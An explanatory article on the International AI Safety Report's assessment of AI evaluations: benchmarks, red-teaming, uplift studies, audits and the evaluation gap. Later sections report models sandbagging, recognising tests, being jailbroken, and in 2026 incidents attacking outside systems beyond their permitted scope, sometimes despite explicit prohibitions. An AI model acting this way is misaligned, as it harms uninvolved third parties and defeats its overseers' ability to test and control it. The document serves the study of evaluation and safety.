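# The International AI Safety Report on the reliability of AI evaluations

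## What the reports are and which testing methods they assess

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired the series since it began in November 2023. Much of each edition concerns evaluations, the systematic assessments that developers, governments and outside researchers use to try to find out what an AI system can do and what harm it might cause. The report judged in May 2024 and again in January 2025 that these tests are useful but cannot establish how dangerous a system will be in real use. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that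 may come too late.

### The commission

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the work to summarising the best existing research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations.

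On the same day, 2 November 2023, the UK government announced that governments and AI companies had agreed a plan for testing advanced models before and after release. Governments would take part in the tests, particularly those for serious harms to national security, safety and society. The plan and the commission to review the science came out of the same meeting, and the resulting reports have since discussed at length how far such tests can be relied on.

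In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration for the reports. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules of procedure. The United Nations and each country at the summit could nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The chair picks the writers, sets the scope and makes the final decision on the wording. Panel members who still disagree at the end may have their views printed alongside the text. The rules also let the writers cite work that has not yet been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review.

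### From the interim report to the 2026 Report

*International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts, including panel members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. It came out on 17 May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit the following week. Bengio kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used his right to dissent and described the general tone as "excessively negative".

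*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was the first full edition. The number of experts rose to 96, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined the nominating bodies. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published on 29 January 2025, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. The report then went to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February.

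Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the drafts this time, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. This is best read as meaning that neither had the final say, since the writers considered all the feedback and used it where they saw a need. The British government provided the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

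In October 2025, the report's writers issued a Key Update, a shorter report between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they did so because an annual report had soon proved too slow. A second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

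Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Over 100 experts contributed. The 2026 Report is narrower in scope than its predecessor, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The panel's member list still included a US Department of Commerce lawyer in July 2025, but the 2026 Report does not list the United States among the nominating countries. This is a sizeable gap in an international panel on AI, since about 64% of the notable models of 2024 came from the US.

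### Why test results matter to governments

Most plans for governing general-purpose AI assume that someone can measure what a system can do. This is clearest in the safety frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, then sets a threshold for it and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has committed to a response, such as tighter security, restrictions on use or a halt. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" tier for models that could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and it requires the company to stop developing such a model until its safeguards meet a set standard.

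Sixteen developers promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks of this sort. The commitments are voluntary but have had some effect on what companies do. In 2025, several developers announced either that a new model had triggered an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards for its release as a precaution.

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and its accompanying Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models should evaluate them. A California law, SB 53, requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.

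Governments also test models themselves. The 2025 Report cites an early case in which the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. By 2026, the US government was asking companies to hold models back during testing. At its request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In an earlier directive, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but chose not to release it publicly.

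### Case studies, benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

The interim report describes four ways of examining a model. The simplest is the case study, in which researchers give a model some chosen tasks and judge the results by eye. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers illustrated its abilities partly with sample outputs on hand-picked tasks.

The International AI Safety Report puts uplift studies under the same heading, although they are experiments. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task, often a potentially harmful one, with an AI system's help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 in 100 people can complete a step in a cyberattack unaided and 35 in 100 can complete it with the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. Researchers want to know this difference because a model that recites alarming facts adds little danger if people manage just as well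 with a search engine.

Benchmarks are the most common method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because every model gets the same tasks, developers can rank models against each other and track progress over time. Many benchmarks measure ability in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Others measure safety. For example, the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, consists of prompts in seven hazard categories, and evaluators assess the model's responses. The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM, runs models through 16 scenarios and scores them on seven metrics, including fairness, robustness and bias.

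Red-teaming, a term from cybersecurity, is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail or misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, which is fixed, a red team adapts to the model's responses. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, the team rewords the request, spreads it over a long conversation or presents it as part of a story. A prompt that gets past the model's safety training is called a "jailbreak". In one automated version of red-teaming, a language model writes attack prompts for another AI system and keeps trying after the first refusal, so testers can try thousands of variations. People are slower, but in long conversations they can find problems that automated attacks miss.

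The 2025 Report includes a checklist for organising a red-teaming exercise. Before starting, the team should decide what it is testing, what kind of attacker it is imitating and what would count as success. The checklist also covers the instructions, resources and access members have during the exercise, and the work of writing up findings and proposing fixes afterwards. Two exercises called "red-teaming" can differ on nearly all of these points.

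Audits reach further back, into how a company made the system. In the interim report the writers distinguish several kinds:

- A *data audit* examines the material on which developers trained a model. Auditors of large internet datasets have found copyrighted work, hateful speech and child abuse material. The New York Times relies heavily on one such audit in its copyright suit against OpenAI.
- A *process audit* looks at other choices in development. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, can contribute to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
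- An *ecosystem audit* deals with the people around the system. Researchers in Kentucky studied how judges' bail decisions changed when the judges had algorithmic risk assessments in front of them.

The January 2025 report defines an audit more formally, as a review of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures, usually by an independent party. Under this definition, an audit examines the company as much as the model.

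### The four layers of the 2025 Report

The 2025 Report has a different arrangement, in four layers that run roughly from the laboratory outwards.

The first layer, *model testing*, consists largely of benchmarks and includes tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model has knowledge that would help someone design a biological weapon. The next layer is *red-teaming*.

The third, *field testing*, assesses risk under ordinary use and now includes uplift studies, which were previously grouped with case studies. One example in the 2025 Report is customer support, where researchers compare how well staff work with and without an AI assistant. The Report suggests borrowing from medicine, where a new drug goes through increasingly realistic trials, from animals to humans, before it reaches the market. A developer could similarly build uplift studies into a staged release, widening access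 as the results come in.

The last layer is *long-term impact assessment*, which covers effects that only appear after many people have used a technology for years. No test before a model's release could measure its effect on jobs, for example, so researchers have to follow employment over time and try to estimate how much of any change is due to AI. Long-term assessment could also cover AI's environmental impact and its influence on how people think.

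The layers of testing measure different things, so a result from one cannot replace a result from another. A benchmark may show that a model can answer questions about viruses. Red-teaming tests whether a determined user can extract those answers despite the safeguards, and an uplift study tests whether the answers help anyone do anything. The practical difficulty for a government deciding about a release is timing, because the most direct evidence about real harm tends to arrive last.

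### What an evaluator is allowed to see

How much any of these methods can reveal depends on the tester's access to the AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes three kinds of access, which the interim report also distinguishes.

An evaluator with *black-box* access can send inputs to the system and read its outputs, much as a customer can. This is enough for most benchmarks and a good deal of red-teaming.

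*White-box* access lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. The evaluator can use the gradients to calculate promising attacks instead of guessing at them. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, giving it a short round of extra training, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

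*Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: training data, code, methods, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. A data audit requires some of this information. It also helps with the other methods, because an evaluator who knows what went into a model has a better idea of where to look for problems.

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, which often makes it hard to test what the models can do. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the evaluator learns something about the safeguard but very little about whether it could give the instructions. To measure that capability, the evaluator needs a version without the refusal training. Only the developer can supply one, and developers sometimes do.

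Companies have reason to be careful about giving auditors full access to a model, because leaked weights would expose trade secrets and could create a security risk. Researchers have proposed safeguards, such as letting auditors work with the full model in a secure environment from which they cannot copy it. Bucknall and Chan also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a finding of "no dangerous capabilities" is based on a thorough search of the model's internals or a few days of questioning it through a chat window.

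## Why the reports say tests cannot establish real-world risk

Even an evaluator with full access to a model can only try a limited number of inputs. Bengio's interim report uses the term "spot checks" for tests in which someone gives the system a set of inputs and looks at the outputs. According to the report, these checks are helpful and necessary, but a good result on the tested inputs does not carry over to untested ones, so spot checks cannot guarantee that a system is safe or reliably estimate the harm it will do. Tests miss hazards, and they can also make a system look more capable or more dangerous than it is.

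Engineers in other fields also test only a sample of conditions. An aircraft maker can extrapolate from its test flights because its engineers know why the aircraft flies. The interim report compares the scientific understanding of general-purpose AI to that of brains or cells, not aeroplanes or power plants. Developers set up a training process in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, but this process doesn't produce an explanation of how the resulting model works. A developer who has watched a model refuse 1,000 dangerous requests therefore has little basis for predicting how it will respond to a different kind of request.

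The International AI Safety Report (2025) gives several examples of model behaviour that changed with the conditions. Safety training could fail when a user wrote in a language that was rare in the training data. Some models that refused harmful requests in a chat still behaved harmfully as agents, meaning systems that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. Researchers could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples of harmful text. Testing the original model in an English chat would not have revealed any of these failures.

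### Why a risk estimate needs assumptions about use

Both editions define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. To estimate the likelihood, an evaluator needs to know how often the system fails in each kind of situation and also how often each situation comes up. If *w* is a situation's share of real use and *f* is the failure rate in that situation, the overall failure rate is

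*r* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Testing provides estimates of *f* for the situations that the evaluators tried. The values of *w* have to come from somewhere else.

The interim report contrasts general-purpose AI with a spam filter, which is easier to test because it has only one job. A sample of ordinary email shows both what the filter will face and how often it makes mistakes. A general-purpose system may give medical advice, look for flaws in computer code and generate pictures. Users also find applications that the developer never planned, so any list of situations to test is incomplete.

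The interim report made these points in separate chapters. The 2025 Report combined them into one argument, that nobody can draw reliable quantitative conclusions about risk from model tests without strong assumptions about patterns of use, and that those assumptions are hard to justify for a general-purpose system. This is the most important step in the reports' case against relying on tests, because it would hold even if every benchmark were free of errors.

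Another difficulty with *f* is that people disagree about what counts as a failure. Whether a sentence is toxic depends partly on the prompt and the user's intentions. Developers often use human ratings as a stand-in, but raters from similar backgrounds may all overlook the same problems. Some failures are much easier to agree on, such as the 2025 Report's example of a chatbot that invents a polling station when a voter asks where to vote. An evaluator can easily check for this, but still needs some idea of how many people will ask a chatbot that question.

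Government testers have accepted the same limit on their own work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model and described the results as a partial assessment of its capabilities at one point in time. They wrote that judging the size and probability of the risks would require considering factors that their evaluation did not cover.

### A worked example

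The following invented example comes from neither edition. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent test prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

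But the bound only holds if the prompts resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind nobody tested, perhaps requests in a rare language, and the system fails on 20% of those requests and no others. The test would show no failures, but the true failure rate would be 1% × 20% = 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million uses.

A true rate of 0.2% happens to fall within the developer's bound of 0.3%. If the developer then runs 100,000 prompts of the same kinds and again finds no failures, the upper bound falls to 0.003%, or 300 failures in 10 million uses. The developer is now much more confident, even though the true number is still 20,000.

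A smaller sample would have done better if the developer had drawn it at random from real use. Among 1,000 such prompts, about ten would have been of the neglected kind, and the chance of at least one failure would have been about 86%. Before release, however, there is no real use to sample. Past use of similar products can help, but people may use a new model in new ways.

Malicious users make the estimate even harder because they look for the neglected 1%. Once someone finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, and a rare kind of use may become common within days.

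### Benchmarks

The 2025 Report names three qualities a good method for measuring risk should have. *Validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability* means that repeating the measurement under similar conditions gives similar results. *Practicality* is whether evaluators can run the test with the time, money and computing power they have. For rigorous work, validity and reliability come before convenience. These aims can conflict. Evaluators increasingly save effort by having one language model grade another, but the grader may favour answers from its own family of models.

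Some problems with benchmarks are ordinary test design problems. A benchmark may have too few questions to support a statistical claim. On a 100-question test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, so a model that scores 85% may not be better. The answer key may also contain errors, so a model can lose marks for correct answers.

Developers train language models on large parts of the internet, which may include test questions and answers, so it can be difficult to tell a new ability from a memorised answer. Small changes to a prompt can also significantly change a model's score, even if a human reader would consider the two versions equivalent.

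Comparisons between models and people also need care. According to the interim report, the "human performance" baseline for ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, came from the annotations of a single graduate student. A model that beat the baseline had therefore outperformed one person. ImageNet does not test dangerous capabilities, but when a model is claimed to outperform experts at biology, it also matters how many experts took part and under what conditions.

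Benchmarks can also underestimate a model's abilities. People can improve a model's performance after training by giving it software tools, better prompts or a program that guides it through a task. According to the interim report, many such techniques raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. An evaluator with a poor set-up may therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability that a more patient user will find. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen. It spent roughly one working day per model on drawing out their abilities, and warned that other set-ups might do so much more effectively.

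The 2025 Report uses the bar exam as an example of a misleading score, since a language model could pass it without being able to write effective legal briefs. The report cites a 2024 case in which a federal court in Texas sanctioned a lawyer for using material that an AI model had made up. An exam designed for people relies on certain abilities tending to go together. Someone who knows enough law to pass will usually also know not to cite a case that does not exist. Nobody had shown that these abilities go together in language models, so a passing score was weaker evidence about a model than about a law graduate.

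Later research has treated this as a general problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the observation that a capability, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a test of bioweapons knowledge merely tracked scores on general knowledge, a government would learn little from the test about a model's knowledge of weapons in particular.

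*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between benchmark tasks and the abilities they supposedly measure can lead to policies that lack sound evidence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues also wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance was unclear, despite rapid progress in the scores. They proposed measuring how long humans take to complete tasks that a model can complete half the time.

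Also, developers can often improve a model's score on a fixed safety benchmark without reducing the risk. For example, they might train the model to refuse the benchmark's questions as written, while it still answers the same questions when they are reworded.

### Red-teaming and uplift studies

Red-teaming avoids some of these problems because testers can change their approach as they go. Finding a dangerous output proves that the model can produce it, but doesn't show how often it will do so in real use or how much harm would follow. In terms of the formula above, the team has shown that one value of *f* is greater than zero, but the corresponding *w* is still unknown.

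The 2025 Report stresses that a red team's failure to find a certain kind of risk does not mean the risk is unlikely. Its main example is jailbreaks, many of which developers missed when they red-teamed their chatbots. According to the interim report, researchers began studying jailbreaks of modern chatbots after ordinary users had discovered them.

The 2025 Report added a concern about the reliability of red-teaming. A red team's findings can depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds it attempts and whether it has automated tools, so two competent teams could find different faults in the same model. The choice of team also affects what counts as a fault. Developers do most of the red-teaming of leading models, and their teams may not share the public's priorities.

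Uplift studies come closer to answering the question governments care about, because they measure what people can do with a model's help. But it is hard to create realistic conditions and choose what to measure. Researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists or let participants finish making a weapon, so they usually study volunteers doing a safer substitute task, such as writing a plan.

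The 2025 Report describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for biological weapons than human experts with internet access. In response, one company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Making a weapon would still have required substantial resources and expertise beyond the plan, and much of the research that could help assess the risk is classified. The results were a good reason for concern about the model's knowledge, but they could not show how much more likely an attack had become, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what equipment they have.

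The methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and the 2025 Report describes all four layers of assessment as necessary. But it also identifies a lack of research on how to combine the results. There is no accepted way to turn a benchmark score, a red team's findings and the result of an uplift study into a probability of harm.

### The evaluation gap

The May 2024 interim report listed immature evaluation methods as one of seven technical factors that contribute to many different risks. The January 2025 edition called the problem the "evaluation gap" and defined it as the shortfall between existing safety evaluations and what governance frameworks and company commitments require of them. Under this definition, a test can be good enough for comparing two models but inadequate for deciding whether to release one of them. The 2026 Report used the term differently, for the failure of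 pre-release tests to predict real-world usefulness or risk.

The clearest evidence in the 2025 Report is that users found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release, and within three weeks researchers had publicised a reliable method for jailbreaking it. The Report cites work by Andriushchenko and Flammarion on whether models trained to refuse harmful requests still refuse when the request is in the past tense.

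This is good evidence that o1's safeguards were weaker than one might have assumed from its release, but not that anyone was harmed. Because it covers only one model, it also cannot be used to estimate how often pre-release testing misses something important.

Some companies had also given evaluators only a few days with a new model before release. METR's evaluation of o1-preview, an early version of o1, is one of the cases behind this criticism. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better on its tests than the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. This is a serious limitation for a safety framework with thresholds, because the company needs to know the most the model can do, and a score from a few days of testing is only a minimum.

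Restricted access could also lead evaluators to overlook high-priority risks if they had no version of the model that answers dangerous requests. Few organisations had the resources for a comprehensive evaluation, and those that did could have conflicts of interest.

These practical failings are different from the problem of unknown use. A company could choose to give evaluators more time and a better version of the model. The evaluators would then know much more about what the model can do, but they would still have to guess what millions of people will do with it. The 2025 Report also mentions that advanced agents might be able to tell a test from real use, which would weaken even a well-designed test.

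### Remedies discussed in the 2025 Report

The International AI Safety Report describes several remedies without recommending any of them. Of these, staged trials, modelled on those for new drugs, most directly address the problem that developers don't know how people will use a system. A limited release gives the developer some information about this before everyone has the system.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A drug trial tests a specific treatment for a specific group of patients, whereas people may find new uses for a general-purpose model at every stage. A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download has no practical way to take them back if a later trial goes badly.

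Other proposals would give outsiders a better chance of finding faults. One is to let them work with the full model in a secure environment. Researchers are also developing audits that use "secure enclaves", which could hide the model's weights from the auditor and the audit's details from the developer. Hiding the details matters because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

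Outside testers may also need legal protection. Someone who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous material can look much like a malicious user, and the company might ban or sue them. Several groups of researchers have argued for "safe harbours" that would protect independent evaluators from prosecution and bans. The interim report already included this idea, and the 2025 edition adds that such schemes would depend heavily on trained evaluators, access to models and incentives for rigorous work, possibly including compensation.

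The most ambitious proposal is to begin risk assessment earlier. Bengio and colleagues criticise AI's "build-then-test" culture, in which most risk assessment takes place after a company has developed the model. In conventional safety engineering, analysts study the possible causes and consequences of an accident before the design is complete, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may ask groups of experts for forecasts or work through the ways each part of a system could fail. This analysis could identify dangerous situations that standard tests leave out.

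A developer could present the results in a "safety case", a structured argument that a product's risks stay below a regulator's limit. Regulators already require these for aviation and medical devices. The developer has the burden of proof, so it isn't enough that nobody has found a problem. For an AI model, the developer might have to argue that it could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

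Safety cases can leave out important hazards, so some researchers want independent experts to write an opposing "risk case". The regulator would need enough expertise to judge between the two. Much of the evidence on both sides would probably still come from benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, so the same doubts would apply to it.

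## Whether better testing can close the gap

Staged trials, outside auditors and safety cases would all produce more evidence about a model. People who accept the reports' judgement of existing tests still disagree about how much this evidence could help. Some expect investment, standards and access to close the evaluation gap. Others think the model is the wrong thing to test, because harm depends on where and how people use it. A more modest view is that an imprecise test can still give a useful warning.

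In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues separate a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how it tends to behave), and judge current methods for evaluating both unreliable. Some of the unreliability comes from the tests themselves. In a multiple-choice benchmark, for instance, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Models can also do worse in a test than elsewhere, a pattern called "sandbagging" that researchers have observed in experiments.

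Other failures show up only in use. In one study that the 2026 Report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In another, researchers looked at more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results.

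### Investment, standards and access

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, treats the gap as a problem that institutions can solve. The first step is to balance standard tests with versions adapted to different languages, cultures and uses. The second is to test a system throughout its life, because it may perform differently outside controlled conditions. The third is to build a profession around testing, with qualified examiners, ways of explaining results to the people affected and protection for companies' secrets. The article suggests borrowing from assurance practices in financial services.

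The fourth step is to fit the tests to each organisation's role, so that a company building a product on someone else's model runs different tests from the model's developer. The last is to give industry, governments, academics and civil society a say in developing evaluations, which should build on the work of safety institutes and standards bodies.

Much of this is under way. Eleven jurisdictions have followed the UK and US in setting up institutes that test models, and Korea and Singapore have jointly tested AI agents for data leaks. According to the roadmap, standardised tests should lower costs for companies that operate in several countries, which would give industry a reason to cooperate.

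The best argument that better testing can close the gap is that many known faults in testing have ordinary causes, such as testers having too little time with a model or no access to a version without refusal training. The 2026 Report adds that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. A government could get that information without any scientific breakthrough.

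But the roadmap is mostly about who should test, when and to what standard. It doesn't offer a method for making a test result predict behaviour in use. The steps on lifecycle testing and on an organisation's role come closest, by moving some of the testing from the laboratory into real deployments.

### The objection that safety is not a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would start with how a model is deployed. In their essay "AI safety is not a model property", which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicised that March, they compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They argue that a question about safety has no clear meaning until someone specifies a context, and that a malicious user can hide that context from the model.

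Phishing illustrates this. A user asks a model for a short email that tells a colleague about a deadline and asks them to open the attached file. This is ordinary office work unless the attachment contains malware, and the model never sees the attachment. An evaluator who counted every such email as a failure would penalize the model for being useful. Evaluators therefore can't assign a value to *f* in the risk formula until someone describes the situation.

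Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the 2026 Report lists Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan among its senior advisers. The 2025 Report's position that risk estimates need assumptions about how AI will be used is close to theirs.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the specific conditions in which they will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream". It addresses questions that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

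*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects their general claim. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and deciding between them takes judgement. An example in the 2026 Report supports this reply. Researchers have shown that developers can filter training data to keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A model without that knowledge is less dangerous in almost any context, although a user could still supply some of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger for everyday text like emails than for rare and dangerous expertise.

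If context matters this much, the people who study particular harms and the people who test models should read each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers to see how the fields of AI ethics and AI safety relate. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

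The two authors developed a list of risks and remedies over three rounds, and one of them then assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract. They found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Transparency and reproducibility bear directly on evaluations, since outsiders can't repeat a test if they can't see how a company ran it. Ethics researchers had dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers had dealt more with anticipating the risks of new capabilities.

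Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score the full text of each paper for how much it engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. The 95.4% figure probably exaggerates the hostility, because a technical paper may have no reason to discuss another field. But it does suggest that the two fields have done little joint work on the doubts they share.

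### Tests as warnings

A developer may not need to know how likely harm is to decide whether to add a safeguard. In 2025, several companies released new models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies only had to decide whether that possibility was serious enough to justify a precaution.

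This episode is the best practical evidence for any of the three views, because the test results changed what companies did. It also relies on what tests show best, which is that a model has some dangerous knowledge. However, it doesn't show that the models were dangerous or that the safeguards prevented any harm. "We cannot rule it out" may also become true of every new model, and it would then no longer help anyone tell them apart.

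Evaluators can also look for warning signs about a model's propensities. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) ran it through simulated hacking exercises. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Such a comparison can be informative even if nobody knows how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

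### Whether behaviour under test carries over

All of these views depend on how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use, and on whether this improves or worsens as models become more capable. Better institutions can close the gap only if there is a stable relationship between the two to measure. A warning system can work even if the relationship is loose, but not if the most worrying models look the safest in tests.

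According to Bengio and colleagues, one of the main developments of 2025 was that it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, an ability called evaluation awareness, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A model's awareness of being tested can distort the result in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. The test can also overstate the danger, because a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. Bad behaviour in a simulation therefore has a comforting possible explanation, which is that the model knew nobody could get hurt.

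Several exercises in 2026 accidentally tested that explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These cases are separate from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. In each case, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The cases involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

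In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

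The researchers then returned to earlier points in the run, altered the evidence and let the model continue. From one of these points, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in 88% when the evidence included signs that the network was real. Either way, it went on to act outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told outright that the system was live and on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative instead.

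A reminder about which systems were in scope also had less effect as the run went on. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After these experiments, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

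### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The institute had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had deliberately given the models internet access. It allowed this access and tested with some safety filters off to find out the most the models could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, with no known real-world harm. Nine of these came from Mythos 5, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious, the model tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise.

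UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). When a long task outgrows a model's memory, the model receives a summary of the earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the network was the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the target.

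After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

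This matters as much for test design as for the safety of one model. Mythos 5's answers would have reassured an evaluator who asked it only about right and wrong. The answers were often correct, but they didn't predict what the model did in the middle of a long, difficult task.

A plain statement of the facts mostly stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment, but it had no effect in the institute's until it became a prohibition. The position of the statement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output and the institute put its additions in a summary of earlier work. This is only a guess, because the researchers were replaying different incidents.

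### More capable models

Both organisations later built simulated exercises and ran newer models through them. Anthropic counted runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into an outside system. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 scenarios and counted how often each reached the final stage of an attack on an outsider. Four models appear in both sets of results.

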